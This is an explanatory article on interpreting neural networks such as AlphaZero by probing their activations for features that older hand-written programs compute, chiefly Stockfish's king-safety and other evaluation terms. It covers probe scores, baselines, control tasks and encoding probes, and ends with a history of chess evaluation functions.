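# Using hand-engineered systems as a reference for interpreting neural networks

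## What it means to use an old system as a reference

For decades, programs that played chess, recognised objects in photographs or transcribed speech depended on features that engineers wrote by hand. A chess programmer decided how much a safe king was worth, and a vision researcher decided how to describe an edge. Neural networks, which learn from examples or practice, now do most of this work better, but nobody wrote down what they compute. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, therefore take a quantity that an old program calculates and look for the same quantity inside a network.

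Chess is a well-documented example. Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, judged positions with a formula that its programmers had written and tuned. One part of the formula scored king safety, in units of a pawn, based on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king and how well the king's own pawns sheltered it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random settings, without access to Stockfish's formula or to human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tests whether AlphaZero's network nevertheless encodes Stockfish 8's king-safety score, along with about two hundred other quantities.

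It takes a little machinery to say what a "yes" would mean.

### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. AlphaZero's calculation starts with 7,616 numbers that describe the board. Most are ones and zeros that mark where each type of piece stands now and where it stood over the previous seven half-moves; a few record castling rights and move counts. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, replaces negative results with zero, and outputs a new set of numbers. AlphaZero has twenty such layers in its main body, and each outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board. These numbers are the layer's activations for that position. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result.

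Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs are good, without assigning meanings to the intermediate activations. An activation in layer 10 may be 3.7 for one position and 0 for another, and nothing in the network's design shows what the difference means.

A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that people chose and coded to describe an input, so researchers can read its definition. To compare it with a network, they need only that it assigns a number to each input. McGrath and colleagues call any function from the network's input to a number a concept. In chess, one concept is the function that gives 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A score for how freely the pieces can move is also a concept, as is Stockfish 8's total evaluation. A concept doesn't have to be useful or match a strong player's judgment. Even a random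 number for each position qualifies, and the researchers used one to check their method. A reference concept is a concept that researchers take from an older system and look for in a network.

### What a linear probe does

The tool for looking is a probe, a small model that tries to predict the concept from the activations. For king safety the procedure runs as follows. The researchers take 100,000 positions and put each one through AlphaZero's network, recording the 16,384 activations at one layer. They also run Stockfish 8's formula on each position and record its score. Then they search for 16,384 weights and one constant such that

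prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

comes as close as possible to Stockfish's score, where the z's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The network itself does not change. With so many weights to adjust, the probe could fit accidents of the sample, so the procedure penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero. The test comes on 30,000 further positions that played no part in the fitting.

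The word "encodes" can mislead here, because Stockfish computes its score from the position, which the network's input already contains. The network's layers can't add to that information, but they can put it into a more convenient form. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image whose pixels have been scrambled or encrypted, which has the same content as the original but is of no use to a viewer. A linear probe is deliberately weak, because a powerful one could work out king safety from the location of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network. If a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, succeeds on a layer's output and does worse on the raw input, the network has already done most of the computation.

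### Scoring the match

The usual measure of success is r², the share of a concept's variance that the probe predicts on unseen data:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the old system's score for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average score over the test positions. The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the average for every position. In an invented example with five positions, the average king-safety score is 0.2.

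| Position | Old system's score | Probe's prediction | Squared error of the probe | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| E | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The probe's r² is 1 − 0.39/0.90, or about 0.57. A perfect probe would score 1, one that always returned the average would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

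Nearly all of the error in this example comes from position E, where the probe predicts only the average. If it had been right about E, r² would have been 0.97. An r² of 0.57 can therefore mean that the network follows the old score loosely everywhere, or that it follows the old score closely except in one kind of position. To distinguish the two, researchers have to look at the residuals, the gaps between the old score and the probe's prediction for individual positions.

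For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescale the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6. They acknowledge that neither scale has a threshold above which a concept is definitely present. They put more trust in steep rises in a score from one layer or stage of training to the next.

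### Three meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that a test treats as correct. McGrath and colleagues use the term for the outputs of Stockfish 8 and of the simpler functions they wrote themselves. They also call the choice arbitrary, since another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different numbers. The term is confusing partly because it can refer to a fact about the input, an opinion about the input, or a fact about the network.

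Whether White has two bishops is a fact about the input. Anyone can check it by looking at the board, and all correct programs will give the same answer. An old system can supply such labels reliably, but so can a few lines of new code. The AlphaZero researchers wrote 116 functions of this kind, for features such as forks, pins and isolated pawns. The definitions still have to be right, though. The researchers' published list describes a "double pawn" as a file with "one or more pawns" of a colour, but chess players mean two or more. This is presumably a mistake in the description, not the code.

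It is a different sort of claim to say that a king is unsafe by 0.8 of a pawn. The GitHub user atduskgreg posted the evaluation table from a 2014 development build of Stockfish for the position after White opens by moving the queen's pawn two squares. For the middlegame, the table gives White 0.74 for king safety and Black 0.94, which leaves White about a fifth of a pawn worse off. That figure doesn't follow from the rules of chess. Programmers chose the bonuses and penalties and kept adjusting them so that the program would win more games. In a forum thread that zenpawn started, *Stockfish eval output*, one participant notes that the bonus for having the move was 17 internal units in Stockfish 7 and had since risen to 20, though the game itself had not changed. The score is correct by definition as a record of what a given version of Stockfish outputs, but it is only an opinion about how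 much danger the king is in.

Many reference concepts mix fact and judgement. Stockfish's "threats" term, for example, depends on which threats exist and on a judgement of how much each one is worth. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may do badly on this term because the network doesn't compute the threats at all, or because it computes them but weighs them differently, and the score alone can't show which.

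An old system contains no information about what a neural network represents. Stockfish's formula assigns a number to a position, which gives us something to compare against, but we have to study AlphaZero to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to that number. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) found no clear counterpart of the hand-written king-safety term in the neural network that replaced Stockfish's formula. Yet the network judged attacks on the king well, often more realistically than the formula did, and they concluded that it had probably found another way to evaluate king safety. Someone who took the old term as the truth about king safety would have concluded that the newer and stronger evaluator neglects it.

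### Why researchers use old systems anyway

The main attraction of an old system is that it can label data with little effort. McGrath and colleagues computed their concepts for every position in 100,000 games from a commercial archive. This let them fit a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeat the process at many points during AlphaZero's training. No panel of grandmasters could label that many positions. A fixed version of Stockfish also gives a position the same score every time, whereas a grandmaster who rated it twice might well give two different answers.

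The labels are also words that chess players already use. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses ten of Stockfish's terms, including pawn structure and king safety, simply to describe the kinds of position in which its method intervenes. It says that modern engines such as Stockfish compute hundreds of these intermediate features. That was true of Stockfish for a long time, but according to its release notes, version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation, so anyone who wants the features now has to run an older version.

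Once a few studies have used a reference, later researchers have a reason to keep using it. McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 because chess writers had already said a great deal about how its play differed from AlphaZero's. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reused Stockfish 8's terms to study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that trains in the same way as AlphaZero. They wanted results that they could compare with the earlier work and that chess players could understand. These are sensible reasons to use Stockfish 8, but they don't show that it was right about king safety.

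### Two ways to be misled

A probe can give a false positive because features of a chess position tend to rise and fall together. Stockfish's king-safety score depends partly on the number and type of attacking pieces, so a probe might predict a fair part of the score from a network that tracked only how many pieces the opponent had left and represented nothing about the king. Testing on new positions does not help, because the correlation holds there as well. It is also hard to vary one feature while holding the rest fixed. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attacking piece. The opponent can capture the queen, but moving it out of danger would expose the king to check, so changing one concept also changes another.

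The opposite danger is missing something important, because a probe can find only what somebody thought to label. McGrath and colleagues say that their list of concepts falls far short of what chess players have learned over the centuries. Such a list may not even cover everything the old program's developers knew. In the same forum thread, zenpawn posted Stockfish's table for an ending with a king and queen against a king and rook. Every row reads 0.00, including the one for material, even though a queen is worth more than a rook. Yet the final evaluation is 5.72 pawns in White's favour. Stockfish's programmers had written special functions for certain endings in a separate part of the program, and the table does not show their output. A researcher who used the table's rows as labels would have recorded zero for every feature of the position.

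### Inherited and independent agreement

How a network came to match an old feature affects what the match is evidence of. The match is inherited if the old system supplied the network's inputs, starting weights or training targets. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) explains that Stockfish's first neural network learned from evaluations of millions of positions. If a hand-written formula produced those evaluations, the network could have picked up the programmers' opinions from them. Stockfish's release notes for version 18 describe new "Threat Inputs", so a probe that finds threats in that network may be finding what the engineers put there. If the network had no access to the old system, as with AlphaZero, the match is independent. An independent match is better evidence that the feature reflects something in the game itself, although a correlated feature can produce one just as easily.

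## What a probe's score can and cannot show

A small invented case shows how badly r² can mislead. Suppose an old chess program scores king safety as

K = 0.8A + 0.6S

where A rates the attackers around the king and S rates the pawn shelter, both on a scale where higher means safer. Suppose also that A and S are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the variance of K is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A linear probe now tries to predict K from four networks that have different things in their activations.

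One network has A and S as separate activations. The probe puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.6 on S, and scores r² = 1. The network's own weights don't affect this score, because the probe supplies its own. The network could pick moves without using pawn shelter at all, and the probe would still score 1. Only an experiment that alters the activations could show whether the network uses pawn shelter.

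The other three networks give the probe a single quantity X, again with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of K is then ρX, where ρ is the correlation between X and K. The mean squared error is 1 − ρ², so r² = ρ². Because X and K both have variance 1, ρ is the average of their product over all positions.

Suppose the old program computes 0.8A + 0.6S and a network keeps only its own blend, X = 0.6A + 0.8S. The product of the two is 0.48A² + 0.48S² plus a term in AS. A² and S² average 1 and AS averages 0, so ρ = 0.96 and r² = 0.92. The network weights S more heavily than A, the reverse of the old program, but r² is only 0.08 below a perfect score.

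A network that has only A gets ρ = 0.8 and r² = 0.64.

The remaining network has M, the number of pieces the opponent has lost, instead of A or S. M correlates 0.9 with K because an opponent with few pieces can't attack much. The probe's r² on this network is 0.81.

So a network with no representation of attackers or shelter outscores one that has correctly computed the larger of the formula's two terms. Researchers need other comparisons, and each rules out only some explanations for a high score.

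### The raw input and the untrained network

The input baseline is the score of the same probe on the network's raw input. McGrath and colleagues computed it for AlphaZero, and it would help detect the network that only counts pieces. A linear probe can count pieces by adding up the inputs that mark them, so it would score at least 0.81 on the raw board, and the piece-counting network would show no gain over the baseline.

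The network that has only A scores 0.64, below the baseline's 0.81, even though finding the attackers takes far more computation than counting pieces. Beating the baseline also would not rule out that a probe relies on a correlated quantity that is hard to compute, such as how freely the enemy pieces can move.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the baseline into a scale. The floor is the r² that a declared set of simple inputs allows, the ceiling is the r² that the full input allows, and the quantity of interest is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

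U = (r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The position determines K exactly, so the ceiling is 1. If the floor is 0.81, the blend network's 0.92 covers a little under 60% of the gap. The correction can be large in practice. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a measure that depends on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells. The raw scores were 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the scores covered similar shares of the gap, 57% and 52%.

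Garg also rescored four influential studies of language models, with mixed results. One had reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. The letter sequences in a place's name already predict world coordinates with an r² of 0.61, but the published probes, on world and US places, explain 63–77% of what the names leave unexplained. For places within New York City, the names reach an r² of 0.33 and the probes 0.22 and 0.36, so these scores do not support the claim that the model has a map of the city. Another study had found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier that uses only the wording reaches up to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is very weak evidence that the model represents truth. When Garg trained the wording-based classifier on number comparisons and tested it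 on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance, while the published probes reached 97%, so that part of the study appears well supported.

Even if a probe scores higher on a network's layer than on the raw input, training may not be the reason. Each of AlphaZero's layers has more than twice as many numbers as the raw input, so even a network with random weights would give the probe many more combinations to use. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation that encoded two coordinates in 256 wavy functions and passed the result through an untrained network. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly.

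Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score is due to training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports this comparison for SynFlowNet, a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step. The reference concepts came from standard chemistry software. One of them, a drug-likeness formula, was also the reward during training, so it was the one training was most likely to teach the network. The probe scored almost the same on the untrained copy for every property, with a difference of 0.005 for drug-likeness, because the network's structure and its description of the atoms already supplied the information.

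The control rules out treating a high score as evidence of learning, but the trained network may still use drug-likeness, since a network can use information that its architecture provides without training. The evidence for AlphaZero is stronger on this point because McGrath and colleagues followed the network from its random starting weights to the end of training, so each concept has its own untrained comparison. Even there, a probe could score well because the network learned something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

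### Random labels

A probe sometimes scores well because it has learned the task itself, even though the network has not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for this in ELMo, a language network, using probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

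A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real task alone would not have revealed that the nonlinear probe was much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units cut its score on the random tags to 80.6% and left its real score at 97.2%. ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second had the higher selectivity (the real score minus the random one), 31.4 points to 26.0. The first layer's small lead may only mean that it makes words easier to recognise.

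Critics found problems with the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control is a poor imitation of a language task because its best solution is a lookup table. The control gives "love" one fixed tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe runs on a random network. Selectivity therefore doesn't isolate the probe's capacity, because it also depends on the activations.

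The random numbers in the AlphaZero study are a weaker version of this control. McGrath and colleagues had removed duplicate positions, so no probe could have predicted a test position's number from the training set. Checking that the score is near zero can catch mistakes in the procedure, such as positions that appear in both sets, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise. A chess version closer to Hewitt and Liang's would assign a random number to something that recurs across positions, such as each arrangement of pawns in front of the king.

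The way labels are randomised can considerably affect a probe's score. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) uses vectors from the language network BERT to predict properties that people associate with words. The predictions were significantly better when each word received random properties but kept its original number of them than when the table of labels was filled entirely with random numbers, although both sets of labels were meaningless.

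A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong, because the piece-counting network would pass any random-label test simply because M predicts K. Random labels guard against a probe that learns the task itself, but they can't show whether the probe is reading the target property or a feature correlated with it.

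### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline gave the network with only A a negative score, 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, even though the network has A. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in language networks and proposed training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer's activations, then taking the difference between their scores. This way, the layer isn't penalized for lacking information that the baseline already has.

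For the chess case, let the baseline be M, and suppose that M equals 0.9K plus noise unrelated to A and S. With two predictors, each of variance 1, the best linear probe has

r² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² − 2ρ₁ρ₂ρ₁₂) / (1 − ρ₁₂²)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their correlations with K and ρ₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For M and A these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The result is 0.86, which is 0.05 better than M alone. The same calculation for the other networks gives the last column below.

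| What the network contains | r² | r² minus the baseline's 0.81 | Gain when added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S separately | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The blend 0.6A + 0.8S | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| M only | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A only | 0.64 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

The network with A now ranks above the one with M, as it should, but only because somebody suspected M and put it in the baseline. The baseline would not correct the score for a correlate that nobody thought of.

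Conditional probing changed an established result about language networks. By the usual subtraction, information about parts of speech appears to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, another language network. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already present in the input layer fades, while information that depends on context persists into much deeper layers. In ELMo, the second layer had 0.04 bits less usable information than the first by the usual subtraction, but 0.02 bits less by conditional probing.

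The conditional gain still has to be compared with the most that any probe could have gained on the same data, as Garg showed with small networks trained to combine the results of several studies. On noisier test data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the maximum possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network therefore recovered about 95% of the available gain both times, although the drop alone would suggest that it did worse on the noisier data.

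### The choice of probe

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse probe, which has most of its weights at zero, can miss information. Suppose a network has 64 activations, one per square, each positive if an enemy queen on that square can be captured. Together they show whether any queen can be captured, but a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often and miss captures elsewhere. For features spread across the board, a low score from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

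Ridge probes penalise squared weights, which shrinks the weights without removing them. The strength of the penalty can change how much training appears to improve a network's score. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image network, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. With a fixed penalty, the trained network scored 0.88 and an untrained copy scored 0.33. The penalty affected the untrained copy more because its activations varied less. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained copy scored 0.66.

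A nonlinear probe can detect structure that a linear one misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than a linear one in several languages, and concludes that a failed linear probe need not mean that the structure is absent. But a nonlinear probe may also compute the structure itself instead of reading it from the network's activations.

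A probe sometimes scores poorly because researchers chose the wrong concept to probe for. Othello-GPT is a network that learned from lists of moves in Othello, a game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to one's own colour. Researchers first probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Garg finds that the linear probe was 74% accurate, while recording who placed each disc and ignoring all flips gives 80%. Later researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe reached 99%. Black and white are the obvious labels to a person looking at a board, but someone who tried only those might have concluded that the network needed a nonlinear probe or hadn't learned the board at all.

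Negative results have received less attention than positive ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks test whether a positive finding is trustworthy, but a null finding is informative only if the probe had enough statistical power to detect the concept. The paper works out a threshold for this. The older chess studies have no such threshold, so their low scores should be interpreted more cautiously than their high ones.

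### The choice of positions

All the figures for K assume that A and S vary equally. If they don't, the score can change even though the network and the formula stay the same. Suppose most kings in the sampled positions sit behind unmoved pawns, so that the variance of S falls to 0.25. The network with only A then scores 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If the sample instead has few attackers, so that the variance of A falls to 0.25 and that of S stays at 1, the same network scores 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31.

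In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found this kind of dependence when they used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-classification network. One method labels each unit with the concept it responds to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Another method, much like a linear probe, finds a direction in the activations for each concept. The concepts were reasonably easy to detect in both collections, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

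Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions disagree because the two sets of photographs differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because quite different weights can give similar predictions in a layer with many overlapping activations. But the disagreement does mean that a probe's weights are a poor guide to where a network represents a concept.

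They recommend probing with data similar to what the network learned from. AlphaZero learned from its own games, but McGrath and colleagues probed it on human ones. They had a good reason, since with a fixed set of positions, a change in score during training must come from the network. But a score on human games may not hold for the positions AlphaZero tends to reach. It would be sensible to probe on both, and also on positions chosen so that M and K diverge.

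### Predicting the network from the features

All these tests predict the concept from the activations, and a perfect score can come from a small part of the network. Suppose a layer has 100 independent activations of variance 1, and two of them are A and S. The probe for K scores 1. If we instead predict the activations from K, K explains 0.64 of the variance of A, 0.36 of the variance of S and none of the rest. That is 1 unit of variance out of 100, so the reverse r² is 0.01. For a network that contains only the blend, r² is 0.92 in both directions.

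In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this reversed test an encoding probe and apply it to networks for speech and text. Their main speech network, wav2vec2, has twelve layers with 768 activations each. They describe about 230,000 moments of recorded speech with five blocks of features: acoustic measurements such as pitch, the probabilities of the different speech sounds, the speaker's identity, grammar, and word vectors. A ridge regression predicts each layer's activations from all five blocks. They then remove a block, refit the regression and record how much more variance goes unexplained. Because the other blocks stay in the regression, this increase measures only the variance that they can't explain without the removed block.

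The two directions give different results for wav2vec2. An ordinary probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But at every layer, removing the acoustic block or the speech-sound block damaged the reconstruction more than removing speaker identity did, so the higher probe score doesn't show that the network mostly represents who is talking. Speaker identity mattered most in the upper layers of a version that Shen and colleagues had trained further to recognise speakers. There the full set of features explained most of the variance, but almost none without speaker identity. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers, even though speech sounds made up a negligible share of the activity.

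These comparisons depend on how many numbers describe each feature. The word vectors had 100 dimensions and the acoustic block had 25. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors to 25 dimensions, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value, and at 10 dimensions it fell to about 29%. A chess researcher who compared one king-safety number with a dozen numbers for pawn structure would face the same problem. Shen and colleagues had more trust in comparisons of the same block across networks.

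Reverse scores also have to be compared with the highest score possible. In one set of cartoon scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues predicted DINOv3's activations from twelve object positions and got an r² of 0.21. Twelve quantities can account for at most twelve directions in the activations, and the twelve largest directions contained 61% of the variance. The highest possible r² was therefore 0.61, and the positions reached about a third of that. For an untrained copy, they reached a twentieth of what was possible. Larger versions of DINOv3 located the objects more accurately, but the positions explained a smaller share of their activity, presumably because larger versions also represent more other things.

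A small share of the variance can still be important. If one layer halves an activation and the next doubles its weight on it, the output is unchanged, but the activation's variance falls to a quarter of what it was. Unexplained variance can also come from familiar concepts. Suppose a network contains the product A × S, because attackers matter more when the pawn shelter is gone. The product has zero correlation with A and with S, so a linear encoding probe would explain none of it, even though the old program's programmers had named both A and S.

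## How chess programmers wrote down chess knowledge, and what they left out

Real evaluation functions have many more terms than the invented K, but they began almost as simply. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, starts from the fact that every chess position has an exact value: with perfect play White wins, Black wins or the game is a draw. Nobody can work it out in practice. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves a side, there are some 10¹²⁰ ways for a game to go, and a machine that checked a million of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A program therefore needs an approximate value, and Shannon suggested this one:

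f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count of a feature minus Black's. The first six are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i are for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and m is for legal moves. If White has one more pawn, one more doubled pawn and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so Black is slightly better. The king's weight is 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

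Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He wrote that the principles behind the formula have only "a kind of statistical validity", and thought one could find a counterexample to almost any of them. Eliot Slater replied in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) that a skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and that programmers would have to reduce them to their simplest form. Shannon's m simplifies mobility in this way, because it counts pointless moves the same as strong ones, while a player thinks of mobility as the freedom to do something useful.

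IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a much larger evaluation function, built into its 480 chess chips. It examined 200 million positions per second on average. According to slides about its design from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, the aim was to include every evaluation term from chess books, along with terms to deal with every known weakness of chess computers and a way to add more if new weaknesses appeared. Because some of these terms address the faults of computers, a researcher who used all of Deep Blue's features as reference concepts would be testing a network for some things that no chess book teaches.

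### Stockfish's terms

The table lists the main terms of the classical evaluation in Stockfish 8, the version that McGrath and colleagues used. The details changed between releases, and the numbers here come from the source code of version 12, which Debian distributes. They are in Stockfish's internal units, in which a pawn is worth a little over 200. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the middlegame and the second for the endgame.

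| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of each piece, adjusted for the square it stands on |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops |
| Pawns | Good and bad formations, such as connected, doubled or isolated pawns |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens (a term each) | How well the piece is placed. A rook on a file without pawns earns 48 and 27 |
| Mobility | Squares that each piece attacks, leaving out those that enemy pawns guard and a few others. A knight with none loses 62 and 81, and a knight with eight gains 33 and 25 |
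| King safety | The king's pawn shelter, enemy attacks on nearby squares, and checks that the enemy could safely give |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, by type of attacker and target. A pawn that safely attacks a piece earns 173 and 94 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with no enemy pawn able to stop them, by how far they have advanced, whether the path is clear and where the kings are |
| Space | Safe squares in the centre on a side's own half of the board, with extra credit for those behind its pawns |

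Familiar terms in a chess program's evaluation can have unexpected values. Chess books usually value a queen at nine pawns, as Shannon did. But in *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, a program whose evaluation closely follows a Stockfish older than version 12, the piece values listed on docs.rs make a queen worth almost 15 pawns in the middlegame and 11 in the endgame.

In the king safety calculation, the queen's weight makes sense only alongside other numbers. Version 12 adds up danger points for each king, partly by multiplying the number of attacking pieces by the sum of their weights. A knight's weight is 81, a bishop's 52, a rook's 44 and a queen's 10, although no player believes the queen is the least dangerous attacker. The same calculation also adds 772 points if the queen can safely give check and subtracts 873 if the attacking side has no queen.

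If the total danger D is above 100, the program subtracts D²/4096 from the king's middlegame score and D/16 from its endgame score. Doubling D therefore quadruples the middlegame penalty, from 244 units at D = 1,000 to 976 at D = 2,000. A linear probe can't square its inputs, so it will fit this term well only if the network has already computed a quantity that grows with D in a similar way. D also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, so some of the correlation between king safety and mobility comes from how the programmers defined king safety.

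A zero in the printed table of terms is also easy to misread. When one side is ahead by roughly seven pawns or more, version 12 saves time by skipping most of the evaluation, and the table shows 0.00 for king safety, which could be mistaken for a judgement that the two kings are equally safe. The space term is always zero once enough pieces have left the board, for example after an exchange of queens.

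### Blending the middlegame and the endgame

Shannon expected that programs would need different principles for different phases of the game, since an exposed king is a weakness in the middlegame but not in the endgame. Stockfish's programmers gave most features two values and blended the totals:

score = w × MG + (1 − w) × s × EG

MG and EG are the middlegame and endgame totals. The scale factor s is normally 1, but it is smaller in endings that are hard to win. For example, version 12 sets s to 22/64, or about a third, when each side has only a bishop besides its king and pawns, the bishops are on opposite colours, and the stronger side has one passed pawn.

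The weight w depends on N, the total value of both sides' pieces without kings and pawns:

w = (N − 3,915) / (15,258 − 3,915)

with w held at 1 when N is above the upper limit and at 0 when it is below the lower one. TalkChess' *SF6 eval command output* has an example from Stockfish 6 with a middlegame total of −3.21 pawns and an endgame total of −2.76. Suppose, for illustration, that the players have exchanged one pair of rooks and one pair of bishops. With the piece values on docs.rs, N falls from 16,540 at the start of the game to 12,324, so w is 8,409/11,343, or 0.74. If s is 1 and we leave out the small bonus for having the move, the score is 0.74 × (−3.21) + 0.26 × (−2.76) = −3.09, which is the total that Stockfish printed. Other sets of pieces would give the same answer.

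"Stockfish's king-safety score" could mean the middlegame value, the endgame value or a blend, so a researcher has to choose. Version 12 also shrinks the total score by 1% for each half-move since the last capture or pawn move. After 50 such half-moves the score is half what it was, even if every piece is back on the same square.

Blending opening and endgame values may suit chess better than other games. やねうら王's *Stockfish DD* (2015), a commentary on Stockfish's code for programmers of shogi (Japanese chess), says that separate opening and endgame values had hardly ever worked in shogi, for unclear reasons.

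### What the search took care of

Shannon warned that the formula works only in quiet positions. Suppose material is level and White's queen captures Black's. The formula now gives about +9, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon considered adding terms for exchanges in progress, but thought it better to follow the moves. The program scores each of White's moves by the Black reply that leaves White with the lowest score, then picks the move with the highest score. In the example, Black's recapture brings the score back to 0. To avoid stopping halfway through an exchange, the program follows forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then applies the formula.

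Stockfish works on the same principle. In version 12, a knight that attacks an undefended queen earns 79 units for the attack and 69 because the queen is undefended. The total of 148 units in the middlegame is less than the value of a pawn, even though the knight threatens to win the most valuable piece on the board. The bonus can be this small because the search will find the capture.

The program doesn't evaluate positions in check, because the search would look at the ways out of check first. If a user asks for the table of terms for such a position, it prints "none (in check)". A researcher who wants labels for these positions has to get them some other way or leave the positions out.

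A network such as AlphaZero's is also used with a search, but it is trained to predict how the game ends, so its forecast has to account for captures that are about to happen. If White is a queen up but will lose that advantage on the next move, the network is right to give the position a low value, despite the formula's +9. McGrath and colleagues found that some of the largest disagreements between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8's total score occurred in positions where a queen could be captured.

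### How a term earned its place

Stockfish's developers judge a change by playing games. The new version plays the old one thousands of times on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, with the search running as usual. They measure the result in Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

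where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 80 points gives 0.61 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

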